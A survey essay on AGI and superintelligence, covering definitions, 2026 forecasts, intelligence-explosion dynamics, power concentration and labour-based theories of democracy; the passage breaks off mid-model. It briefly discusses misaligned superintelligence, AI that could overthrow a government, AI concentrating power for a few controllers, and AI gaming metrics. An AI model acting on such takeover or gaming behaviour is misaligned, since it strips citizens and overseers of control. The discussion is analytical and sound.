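# Artificial general intelligence, superintelligence and the future of democratic institutions

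## What AGI, superintelligence and democracy mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, at least as well as a typical person. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every cognitive field, including strategy and persuasion. Many of the largest AI organisations now aim to build AGI within the next decade, as Genewein, Franklin and colleagues note in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), and some people in the industry think it is already here. Governing a country is mostly cognitive work, such as drafting rules, weighing evidence, settling disputes and setting priorities, so AGI could do most of it. Political theorists, economists and AI researchers disagree about what would then happen to elections, courts and parliaments, and how much say ordinary people would have in running their own affairs.

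Some of the disagreement is about what the terms mean. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions of AGI. The meaning of "democracy" is no more settled.

### How broad, and how good

Any claim about AGI combines two measurements: how many kinds of task a system can do, and how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do little else. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that the first large language models, which learned to predict text, were general but barely articulate. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scale uses both measurements. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a general system counts as "competent" on this scale if it performs at the 50th percentile of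 skilled adults across most tasks, "expert" at the 90th, "virtuoso" at the 99th, and "superhuman" if it outperforms everybody.

Most disagreement about the definition of AGI is over the level of ability required. In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal (2023) use the level of the median human. Surveys of experts often use a similar standard, a machine that can do most jobs as well as a typical person. But Sarma and colleagues also describe a much stricter one, under which the machine must match the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) reserves the term "full AGI" for something close to this stricter standard.

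*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides intelligence into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition, and proposes comparing AI systems on each with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. Suppose a system outscores 70 per cent of those adults on all ten. It is AGI by the typical-person standard but falls far short of the best-expert standard, since three in ten adults still do at least as well on any given faculty. A government could replace a great many clerks with such a system, but a cabinet would have no special reason to defer to it on whether to go to war. Worries about people losing their economic usefulness therefore begin at the typical-person standard, while worries about deference to a wiser machine belong nearer the best-expert standard.

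Real systems have more uneven abilities. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and soon afterwards Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there". No test of AGI is generally accepted, and *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) notes that neither man offered one or defined the term. The evidence is mixed. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which the player must work out the goal of an unfamiliar environment without instructions, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels. Its overall score in the standard setup was 62.7 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. On AutomationBench it scored 41.4 per cent. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*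 (2026) reports that Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI in two to three years and has proposed an "Einstein Test" for it. Hardly any human would pass such a test if it required ability like Einstein's.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and that the party claiming AGI chooses the tasks. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that such choices always reflect values. Their clearest example is OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI by whether it outperforms people at "most economically valuable work". A definition based on economic value leaves out much of what citizens do, such as serving on a jury or deciding how to vote, because there is no real market for that cognitive work.

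### Beyond AGI

Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go but does not qualify, because it could do nothing else. Physics and the inherent difficulty of some computations would still limit a superintelligence.

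Even without superintelligence, AI has an advantage over people because anyone with the hardware can copy a digital system exactly, including whatever it has learned. A tax authority needs years to train an inspector, but it could start the ten-thousandth copy of an AI inspector in moments. So even AGI at the level of a typical person would affect politics more like a new population than a single new worker.

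An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability that occurs when AI does the research that improves AI. Each round of research produces faster or more capable systems, which laboratories then use for the next round. How explosive the growth is depends on whether each round takes less time than the last. Under exponential growth, ability doubles at a fixed interval, such as every year. Under hyperbolic growth, the growth rate itself rises with ability. If the speed of improvement is proportional to the square of current ability, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes twelve months, the next takes six, then three, and infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. No physical process does that, and Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend the curve into an S shape well before then, because even fully automated research needs training runs,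 experiments, chips and electricity, and because repeated self-improvement often levels off. Nobody knows where the curve would bend. Even a few quick doublings might be enough to matter politically, though, if they let one laboratory get far ahead of all the others between two sessions of a legislature.

Alignment concerns what an AI system tends to do rather than what it can do. An aligned AI reliably does what the people directing it intend, whoever they are. An AI that faithfully helps a dictator find dissidents is aligned with the dictator. AI companies often use the word more broadly, for systems that are beneficial as well as controllable, which can obscure the most important question here, who controls the system. As Lazar and Pascal remark, calling a system controllable presupposes that someone controls it.

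### Four things "democracy" can mean

A country could hold elections in which parties campaign, votes are counted honestly and losers leave office, yet the winners always adopt an AI's advice on matters such as the budget, sentencing law and when to close a border. Officials could come to do this without being forced, because the advice kept turning out better than their own ideas and overruling it came to look reckless. Lazar and Pascal fear something similar. They think that if AGI is better than most people at governing, officials will be tempted to let it carry out tasks, then choose the tasks, and eventually set society's priorities.

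This country meets the least demanding definition of democracy. Risse's *Artificial Intelligence and the Past, Present, and Future of Democracy* describes a tradition, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, that emphasizes the peaceful removal of rulers. Competitive elections still achieve that here, so a minister who takes bribes can lose her seat. But elections no longer change policy, because the winner follows the same advice the loser did.

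Limits on rulers can exist without elections. Risse draws on the political scientist David Stasavage, who found that rulers in many early societies around the world, including some hereditary ones, governed jointly with councils that were not subject to their whims. Today constitutions, courts and legislatures limit rulers. In the imagined country these limits survive, provided that the judges have not also started to adopt the AI's advice. A court can strike down a law whether a person or an AI drafted it. The legislature is the weak point because a parliament and a government that both take the same advice from the AI have little left to check in each other.

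Political equality means that each citizen counts for as much as any other in collective decisions. Ancient Athens pursued it partly by lottery, choosing fifty men at random from each of ten tribes to serve for a year on its Council of 500. Women had no political role, and enslaved people did much of the work that left citizens free to attend, so this was equality within a minority. In the country with the AI, every adult still has one vote of the same weight, so citizens are formally equal. Whether they are equal in practice depends on who can adjust the AI. If a company's engineers or a minister's staff can change its instructions, they have an influence over decisions that ordinary voters lack. If nobody can, citizens are equal mainly in that none of them controls what the AI does.

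The country has lost, or nearly lost, collective self-government, meaning people's real control, as equals, over the rules and priorities they live under, including the power to change them. Policy there may still match what people want, but only because the AI worked out their wishes, and they had no part in the decision.

Elected officials already rely on experts, and few finance ministers redo their economists' forecasts. But a minister can overrule the economists, who also disagree with one another in public. If an AI's advice is always followed, as in the example, that could be because citizens choose to follow it or because they can no longer do otherwise. If a party campaigned on ignoring the AI, won, and then did ignore it, the citizens would have kept the power to govern themselves all along. If the party won but found that nobody in the ministries could draft a budget any more,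 the citizens would already have lost that power, perhaps years before anyone noticed. Whether such a loss matters if the AI governs well is a question about legitimacy, meaning the right to rule as distinct from the ability to rule well.

### Power, and the institutions that restrain it

The citizens of this country might well be richer and healthier than any people before them, and in one sense they would have gained power. *Power to* is the ability to bring things about, such as curing a disease or building a bridge. *Power over* is the ability to get one's way with other people even when they resist. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* covers both with one definition, adapted from the sociologist Max Weber: an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, "including over the resistance of others". It helps to separate the two when thinking about democracy.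 An AI that gives everyone good medical advice increases people's power to do things without necessarily giving anyone power over others. If a security ministry uses the same AI to read every citizen's messages, the ministry gains power over the citizens. We can therefore infer very little from a forecast of abundance about who will be in charge.

Stead and Hobbs distinguish political, economic, military and epistemic power, which is control over facts and knowledge. Power concentration is a shift in which very few people come to control decisions that many could once influence. It can start with any of these kinds of power and spread to the others. For example, a firm that owns the AI a government depends on can turn economic power into political power.

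Democratic institutions exist largely to divide and restrain power over people. Elections let voters dismiss a government, and how they are run matters. In 1856, Victoria, Australia, introduced official ballots that voters marked in secret, which made buying votes much harder because the buyer could no longer check how someone had voted. Legislatures make law and control public money. Courts hold the government to the law. The civil service carries out decisions, and Risse warns that a bureaucracy can develop dynamics of its own until citizens no longer see themselves as governing. The armed forces hold the means of coercion, so much depends on whether soldiers would refuse an unlawful order. The press tells voters what their rulers are doing. In the early United States, distances were so great that a historian quoted by Risse wrote of a "quarantine" of government from society, which better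 postal services and newspapers eventually eased.

All of these institutions depend on the labour of large numbers of people, who can refuse, leak, resign or stall. If AI takes over that labour, people will no longer hold the positions that let them do so.

### Three questions that sort the scenarios

Writers on AGI and democracy often reach opposite conclusions because they have different futures in mind. Most of these futures can be sorted by whether the AI is aligned, how fast it arrives, and how many actors control it.

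Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages of AI progress: when a capability first exists, probably inside one company; when it is deployed in ordinary products and workflows; and when it measurably affects society. The gaps between stages can be long. American manufacturing took two to four decades to see productivity gains from electricity. The early gaps can also be short, as when ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Legislatures and courts can adapt to a change that takes a generation, but they may hardly register one that takes a few months.

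The number of controllers depends on whether one counts those who build models, own computing capacity or make chips. Many companies build AI models, but Stead and Hobbs report that three of them (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, and that one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced chips. A government might also take over a company's systems by law or by force. Speed also affects control, because an intelligence explosion in one laboratory could suddenly give it a lead that its rivals cannot close.

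If an aligned AGI spreads over twenty years through hundreds of competing firms and public agencies, nobody is in a position to seize the state. The more likely danger is that ministries hand over one task after another, each time for a sensible reason, as in the example country.

If an AI system is aligned with the intentions of those who direct it, but an intelligence explosion puts one company or one president's office far ahead of everybody else within months, alignment becomes part of the danger for the rest of the population. The system will do what its few directors intend, and they may intend to ignore a court or cancel an election.

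How many actors control AI matters much less if the AI is not aligned. If a misaligned superintelligence arrives quickly, ten governments that cannot direct their systems may be no better off than one, and dictators would risk losing control along with democracies.

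## How likely AGI and superintelligence are

None of these futures can happen unless somebody builds AGI. A common view is that this is unlikely, but likely enough that governments should prepare for it. Defenders of this view reject a probability near zero because there is no known barrier to AGI, progress is rapid, investment is enormous and many experts take the prospect seriously. They also doubt that the probability is high, citing limits on computing power, data and experiments, as well as slow adoption, unclear definitions and a history of failed predictions. The chance that democracy is lost if AGI does arrive is a separate estimate.

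A probability estimate also needs a specific event and date, because the evidence from 2026 has very different implications for AGI by 2030, AGI by 2100 and superintelligence by 2100.

### What AI could do by late 2026

In November 2026 AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove for 167 years, and a computer checked every step. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists other results from the same ten days, including a candidate framework for quantum gravity and a series of solved combinatorial conjectures, some of which a 16-year-old solved by running her own AI pipeline on a laptop. In September an OpenAI model had solved another Millennium Prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. This took 88 hours, according to Patel's *The avalanche that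 hit math is coming for AI development* (2026).

AI can now beat the best people at work that used to count as a pinnacle of human intelligence, but this is weaker evidence of generality than it looks. A system can try thousands of approaches to a proof and learn from the ones that work because a program can check the results, which isn't possible for a budget or a ceasefire offer. Even in mathematics, VentureBeat notes, people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel fairly replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either, though in saying so he concedes that the ability is narrow.

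Outside mathematics and programming, the gaps are larger. Even Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, describes current AI as worse than people at almost everything, and says, for example, that GPT-6 cannot do the job of Patel's video editor. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that AI still cannot do any job from 2022 from end to end, not even a translator's. The typical-person standard for AGI requires nearly all cognitive work. AI in late 2026 does not yet qualify, because it is far above that standard in some of this work but below it in much of the rest.

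### Why the probability is not close to zero

Human brains are physical systems that do general cognitive work, and nobody has shown that computers cannot do the same. theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that if AI lacks a skill, a company can pay enough people to record themselves using that skill, then train the next model on the recordings. This might work well for bookkeeping, but it is less convincing for work such as running a central bank, which few people do and whose results take years to show. There would be few recordings and no quick way to tell the good ones from the bad. These problems are a reason to expect delay, but they are unlikely to be permanent.

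The premise about rapid progress looks much stronger than it did a year ago. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), a writer on AI, reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 40 per cent at the end of 2025 to 94 per cent by September 2026. Todd had predicted 32 per cent for the end of 2026 and was more bullish than most. Forecasters also tended to expect that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take a person three hours 80 per cent of the time, and it reached that point in April.

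We cannot tell from a steep trend when AGI will arrive, because nobody knows which point on the curve corresponds to it. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, who make forecasts for the AI Futures Project, acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that they do not know how long a task an AI would have to manage before a company could do without human programmers, or whether any finite length would be enough.

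Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that AI infrastructure made up most of American GDP growth by the end of 2025. This spending pays for training runs and experiments, so it raises the chance of AGI while it lasts. But it cannot grow faster than the economy forever. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expect growth in both training compute and research staff to slow, which would also slow progress unless AI took over enough of the research.

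### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Forecasts of AGI within a few years rest mainly on this possibility. The best evidence comes from an eleven-week study of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic commissioned the study, and METR published its report on 5 November 2026. METR combined many tests into one score and estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate, or about 29 points a year instead of 15. It guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the 1.9 estimate, and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were.

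If progress runs at 1.9 times its old rate and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take the same figure from the report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was under 4 per cent in even their most aggressive model. They now all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. With 1.1 in place of 1.9, however, the same calculation gives only 1.08, which would not be surprising.

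Outsiders cannot easily tell which figure is nearer the truth. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful, and that the company was about to go public at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion. Most of the other evidence also comes from the laboratories, as Way Into AI notes in *What mattered · week 47* (2026). Anthropic reports, for example, that its AI, Claude, led more than 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. This measures how much work the company hands over to Claude, but not how much faster the work gets done.

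Patel found the evidence persuasive. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but now expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, perhaps as early as 2027. Patel's main argument compares AI research to mathematics. AI is very good at well-defined problems with measurable answers, and much of AI research consists of such problems, because a laboratory can see at once whether a new training recipe gives a lower error on text the model has not seen. Cindy Wu objects that most of the work is choosing a measure that AI systems cannot game. Patel replies that good measures already exist, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never played.

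Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts much of METR's evidence but thinks people have concluded too much from it. METR studied the automation of AI research, but forecasters' disagreement is about the next step, from AI that is superhuman at AI research to AI that is superhuman at everything. If that step requires data from hospitals, courtrooms and factories, collecting the data could delay it even if AI research speeds up a great deal. People who already expected such a delay have no reason to change their minds because of METR's report. Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic's gains came partly from extra computing power for experiments, and better algorithms do not increase the supply of chips.

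Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs. Most of the improvement in data came from better methods of filtering text and generating synthetic text, which AI researchers can develop without expertise in any other field. An AI that automated AI research could presumably develop such methods too. But the finding concerns models that learn to predict text, so it is less relevant to skills that people rarely write down, such as chairing a tense meeting.

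Patel expects automated research to produce as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-6 in 2026. That would require progress at about six times its usual rate, while METR's estimate is 1.9 times.

AGI could also arrive without an intelligence explosion, but more slowly, so the bottlenecks are mainly evidence against early dates. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that the AI safety debate should centre on such an event.

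### Who has been right so far

People have often predicted too much too soon. By September, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions, and only one had come true, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five is a small sample, and the site picks the most prominent predictions, which tend to be extreme. Some of the misses were also fairly close. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrongly predicted that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025, but by May 2026, according to Salvaggio, the company was claiming that AI wrote 80 per cent of its own code.

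Todd looked at a wider range of forecasts, covering the 18 months to October 2026, and found that forecasters had instead mostly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months typically took between six and eighteen. In a survey from December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem like those of the Millennium Prize, but AI did so in less than two years. Todd himself had estimated a 7 per cent chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

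*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in 2025, described superintelligence arriving by the end of 2027 and drew much ridicule. Lifland and Kokotajlo first calculated that actual progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75 per cent. Todd puts the figure at 70 to 90 per cent. By these estimates, the scenario was too fast, but much closer to actual progress than what most of the people who dismissed it expected.

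These two records are partly about different things. Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast test scores and AI companies' revenue would rise. Several of the famous misses were predictions about jobs, where cautious forecasters have done well. Todd and most others expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. AGI is defined by what a system can do, so the underestimates are more relevant to whether it will arrive. But they come largely from work that is easy to score, and AGI would also have to do work that is hard to score.

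Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI solved Millennium Prize problems. Many of them now want to wait for something else, and Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, calls this a "neverending shell game". Sceptics should be less confident once AI has passed a test they chose, although it may have been a poor test of generality.

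Even careful forecasters keep revising their timelines. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains why Kokotajlo's median forecast for fully automated programming moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 in three months. The change may be a sensible response to new evidence, but it suggests that nobody should treat such dates as accurate to the nearest year. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. It is still unknown how well this skill carries over to questions as unusual as the arrival of AGI.

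### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, make the best-known case that AI will change the world slowly. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean trivial. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species, autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. They use "normal technology" to describe current AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend how to treat it.

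Narayanan and Kapoor's model separates progress in the laboratory from turning it into useful products, and both from adoption across society, with delays at each stage. Their examples, as summarised by Prospect magazine, are hospital systems that predict conditions such as sepsis, which often fail in real use, and self-driving cars, which took far longer than expected because traffic produces so many unusual situations. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to take decades to transform most fields, even if models keep improving quickly.

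Much of what happened in 2026 fits this. Thompson notes that radiologists' employment and wages are still rising, ten years after Hinton's warning. Many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, but Narayanan observes that they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. Adoption has nevertheless been faster than expected. Most forecasters on Todd's panel thought AI would assist with 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7 per cent. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

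Slow adoption matters much more for the effects of AGI than for whether anybody builds it. AI research is the one field where adoption could bring AGI closer, and adoption there is unusually fast if Anthropic's figures for Claude are right. The people who build the tool also use it, and they don't need approval from a body such as a hospital board. An intelligence explosion would require rapid adoption in only a handful of companies.

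Narayanan's position on self-improving AI seems to have softened. In remarks that O'Reilly quotes, Narayanan said that self-improving AI, if it came, would follow the usual patterns. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a keynote from July, says that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as self-improvement. Narayanan still thinks that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, and that people would keep the tasks that are hard to specify, which would limit the speed of the whole process. Narayanan also warns that automating tasks does not guarantee faster progress, though METR's report is some evidence that progress did get faster at Anthropic, at least as measured by test scores.

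According to theahura, the dispute depends entirely on whether AI will keep gaining abilities until it can do everything people can. If it does, it can also do the loosely specified work that Narayanan reserves for people, including managing other AI. This seems right, and it means that the normal-technology view rests more on assuming a lasting gap in AI's abilities than on evidence for one. Another reply, *ai is not normal technology*, attributes the essay's popularity mostly to people wanting it to be true, which may be true but is not evidence for or against the essay's claims. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, think it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*.

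### Current forecasts

The latest large panel expects AGI later than most of the people quoted so far. The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters, and between 20 April and 11 May 2026 it asked them when AGI would arrive. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10 per cent of experts on 90 per cent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person, which is a much stricter standard than matching a typical person. The median answer was 2050, according to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The panel answered before the mathematical results of the autumn and before METR's report, and its forecasts about FrontierMath were among those that Todd found too slow. These facts suggest that the same people would name an earlier date today, but not how much earlier.

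Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* is at the other end. In October it predicted simply "AGI 2027". Lee points out that the report does not define AGI, so nobody will be able to score the prediction. Of the ten predictions in the previous year's report, two were right, five partly right and three wrong.

On 27 November, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo gave more precise figures in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). They disagree about whether AI could make the use of a fixed stock of chips and data many orders of magnitude more efficient before the gains ran out. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give that possibility much credence. But his view has also changed since 2025, when he appeared on a podcast episode called *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, estimated the chance of superintelligence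 within a single year, as reported in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Who | When | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP panel, in Lee | April–May 2026 | AI outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at up to five times the cost | Median 2050 |
| Erdil, in Patel | November 2026 | An intelligence explosion yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 | About 20% (10–20% in conversation) |
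| Erdil, in Patel | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Kokotajlo, in Patel | November 2026 | An intelligence explosion yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 | Over 50% |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, with no deliberate slowdown | 35–65% |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
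| Christiano, in Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, with no slowdown | 1 in 3 |

Apart from LEAP's, these forecasts come from individuals who chose to speak publicly, and people who expect nothing dramatic have less reason to do so. The table therefore probably makes early dates look more popular among experts than they are. Still, it shows that informed people do not treat AGI as a remote possibility, since even the latest date in it is within the lifetime of most people now alive.

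### Where "low" is still defensible

A low probability of AGI by 2030 is reasonable if the standard is strict. LEAP's median is twenty years later, and someone who takes the data bottleneck seriously can point out that nobody has yet shown AI research spilling over quickly into everything else. A figure of 15 or 20 per cent is reasonable on these grounds, but much less than 10 per cent is hard to justify. Even Erdil, the sceptic in the debate, gives 10 to 20 per cent to an explosion that produces AI better than any human expert within about three years. Such an AI would also be AGI, so the chance of AGI in that period is at least as high and probably higher. A low probability is already doubtful if AGI only has to equal a typical person at nearly all cognitive work.

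Even if AGI is unlikely by 2030, it could still be likely this century. Suppose the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is 15 per cent, or about 4 per cent a year over four years. If the annual chance stayed the same, the probability of AGI by the end of 2100 would be 1 − 0.96⁷⁴, or about 95 per cent. At 1 per cent a year, it would still be 52 per cent. To keep the total below 20 per cent, the annual chance would have to average no more than about 0.3 per cent, less than a tenth of the initial 4 per cent.

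The annual chance of AGI could well fall. Investment might collapse after current methods reached a dead end, or governments might ban AGI and enforce the ban for generations. But the probability for the whole century is low only if such a long stall is the most likely outcome, and the evidence from 2026 gives little reason to expect one. It is consistent to think that AGI is unlikely by 2030 and very likely by 2100.

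The probability of superintelligence this century is at most the probability of AGI multiplied by the probability that superintelligence follows it. If AGI has an 80 per cent chance, superintelligence has a chance below 10 per cent only if it follows AGI less than one time in eight. That is hard to defend when AI already outdoes the best mathematicians at some problems, and when a laboratory with AGI could run thousands of copies of it for decades. It is easier to defend under Genewein and colleagues' definition, which requires a system to outperform tens of thousands of coordinated experts, or if governments allow AGI but nothing more capable. Calling the probability of superintelligence by 2100 "low" is therefore a minority position, though easier to defend than saying the same of AGI. "Low" remains reasonable for superintelligence by 2030, because every step would have to happen quickly,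 including the step from AI research to other fields, which Tadepalli thinks nobody has yet shown to be easy.

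## Does democracy depend on the value of human labour?

AGI could do nearly all the cognitive work that people are now paid for, and capable robots could do much of the rest. This would affect more than wages. One influential explanation of democracy is that elites agreed to share power with ordinary people because they could not manage without them. If so, a technology that makes people's work worthless would also weaken their hold on government. The argument has four steps:

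1. Elites conceded the vote partly because they needed ordinary people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
2. Elites go on accepting democracy partly for the same reason.
3. AGI would remove most of that need.
4. Elites would therefore have less reason to share power.

Step 2 is easy to overlook. People may set up an institution for one reason and keep it for another, so even a perfect explanation of how democracy began would not show whether it can survive AGI. The conclusion is also only about what elites would have reason to do, and they may not do it.

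Ordinary people stand to lose their leverage over rulers, meaning the losses they can impose by refusing to work, pay taxes, fight or obey. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* describes citizens' leverage since industrialisation as historically unusual. Factories brought workers together in cities, where they could organise strikes, while states came to depend on mass taxation and on people's willingness to make sacrifices in war. There is still no accepted theory of which of these developments, if any, caused democracy.

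### Soldiers, taxpayers and workers

*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews the literature on the historical evidence, concentrating on countries where rulers led the move to democracy. Most of the laws that gave Europeans universal suffrage date from around major wars, and rulers found it easier to raise large armies when they extended political rights at the same time. A government can promise money or land to the men it asks to fight and break that promise once the war is over, but the vote is harder to take back.

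The timing fits other explanations too. Wars also bring down governments, as in Germany in 1918, so a new suffrage law may result from a collapse rather than a bargain with soldiers. Mass armies don't always bring democracy either. The Soviet Union conscripted millions of men without letting them vote out their rulers. Step 2 looks especially weak because the United States ended the draft in 1973 and France released its last conscripts in 2001, and neither country took the vote away from anyone.

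Wars also cost money, and citizens who paid higher taxes for them demanded the vote in return. Governments still depend on ordinary people's earnings. Taxes on employment supplied just over 67 per cent of government revenue in the United States in 2024 and 46 per cent in the United Kingdom, according to Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* Von Knebel thinks that governments' need for taxpayers might continue to protect citizens after armies no longer need them. But if wages disappeared, so would the taxes on them, and a government that relied on taxes from a few AI companies would have more reason to listen to those companies. Taxpayers' leverage is probably limited already, because employers usually deduct income tax before paying wages, so most workers could withhold it only by giving up work.

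Industrialists came to depend on educated workers, so policies such as universal schooling began to benefit elites too. But von Knebel points out that schooling takes decades to pay off and its benefits spread across the whole economy, so a single factory owner had little reason to support it.

Boix's *Democratic capitalism at the crossroads* gives a more convincing version of the argument, in which the kind of labour matters. The factories of early industrial Manchester mostly employed unskilled workers at low wages, and at most the better-off townspeople got the vote. The assembly line then created demand for semi-skilled and skilled workers. Their wages rose, incomes became more equal, and the rich had less to fear from letting everyone vote.

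This history also shows that workers do not gain political power just because employers need them. Manchester's mill owners needed their workers. Guatemala's landowners relied on forced labour until 1945, and forced labourers had little political power. Workers have leverage only if they can refuse to work, and refusing is much easier for people who have scarce skills, savings or a union.

Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of democracy. Countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic, and Libyans, who owned 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, still needed NATO's air power to overthrow Muammar al-Qaddafi. But gun ownership is a poor test of this theory. Unarmed strikes and riots can frighten a government, and even a revolt that is sure to fail can be expensive to put down. Earl Grey, the prime minister behind Britain's electoral reform of 1832,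 is supposed to have said that his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

Mass armies, mass taxation, mass schooling and industrial cities all appeared within about a century of one another, in a fairly small number of countries, so it is very hard to tell which of them mattered. The evidence makes it plausible that citizens' leverage helped bring about democracy, but it does not show how much of democracy would remain without that leverage.

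### Why rulers might give up power

Acemoglu and Robinson (2005), in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, model the fear of revolt mathematically. A rich minority rules a country and receives a share θ of all income. The poor majority has no vote, but it can occasionally revolt, perhaps after a war or during an economic crisis. A revolt destroys a share μ of the country's output, and the poor divide the rest among themselves. The poor receive 1 − θ of the original income without a revolt and 1 − μ after one, so they gain from revolting when θ is greater than μ.

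The rich can respond in three ways. They can promise to redistribute income, but once the crowds go home, nothing makes the rich keep their word. They can use force. Or they can give the poor the vote, which is a more credible promise because the poor majority will then set taxes itself.

In a democracy the poor choose a tax rate τ on all income, and the government divides the proceeds equally among everybody, including the rich. Taxes also waste a share C of national income, for instance by discouraging investment. C rises more and more steeply as the tax rate goes up, which is why the poor do not take everything. They choose the rate at which C′(τ), the extra waste from a slightly higher tax, equals (θ − δ)/(1 − δ).

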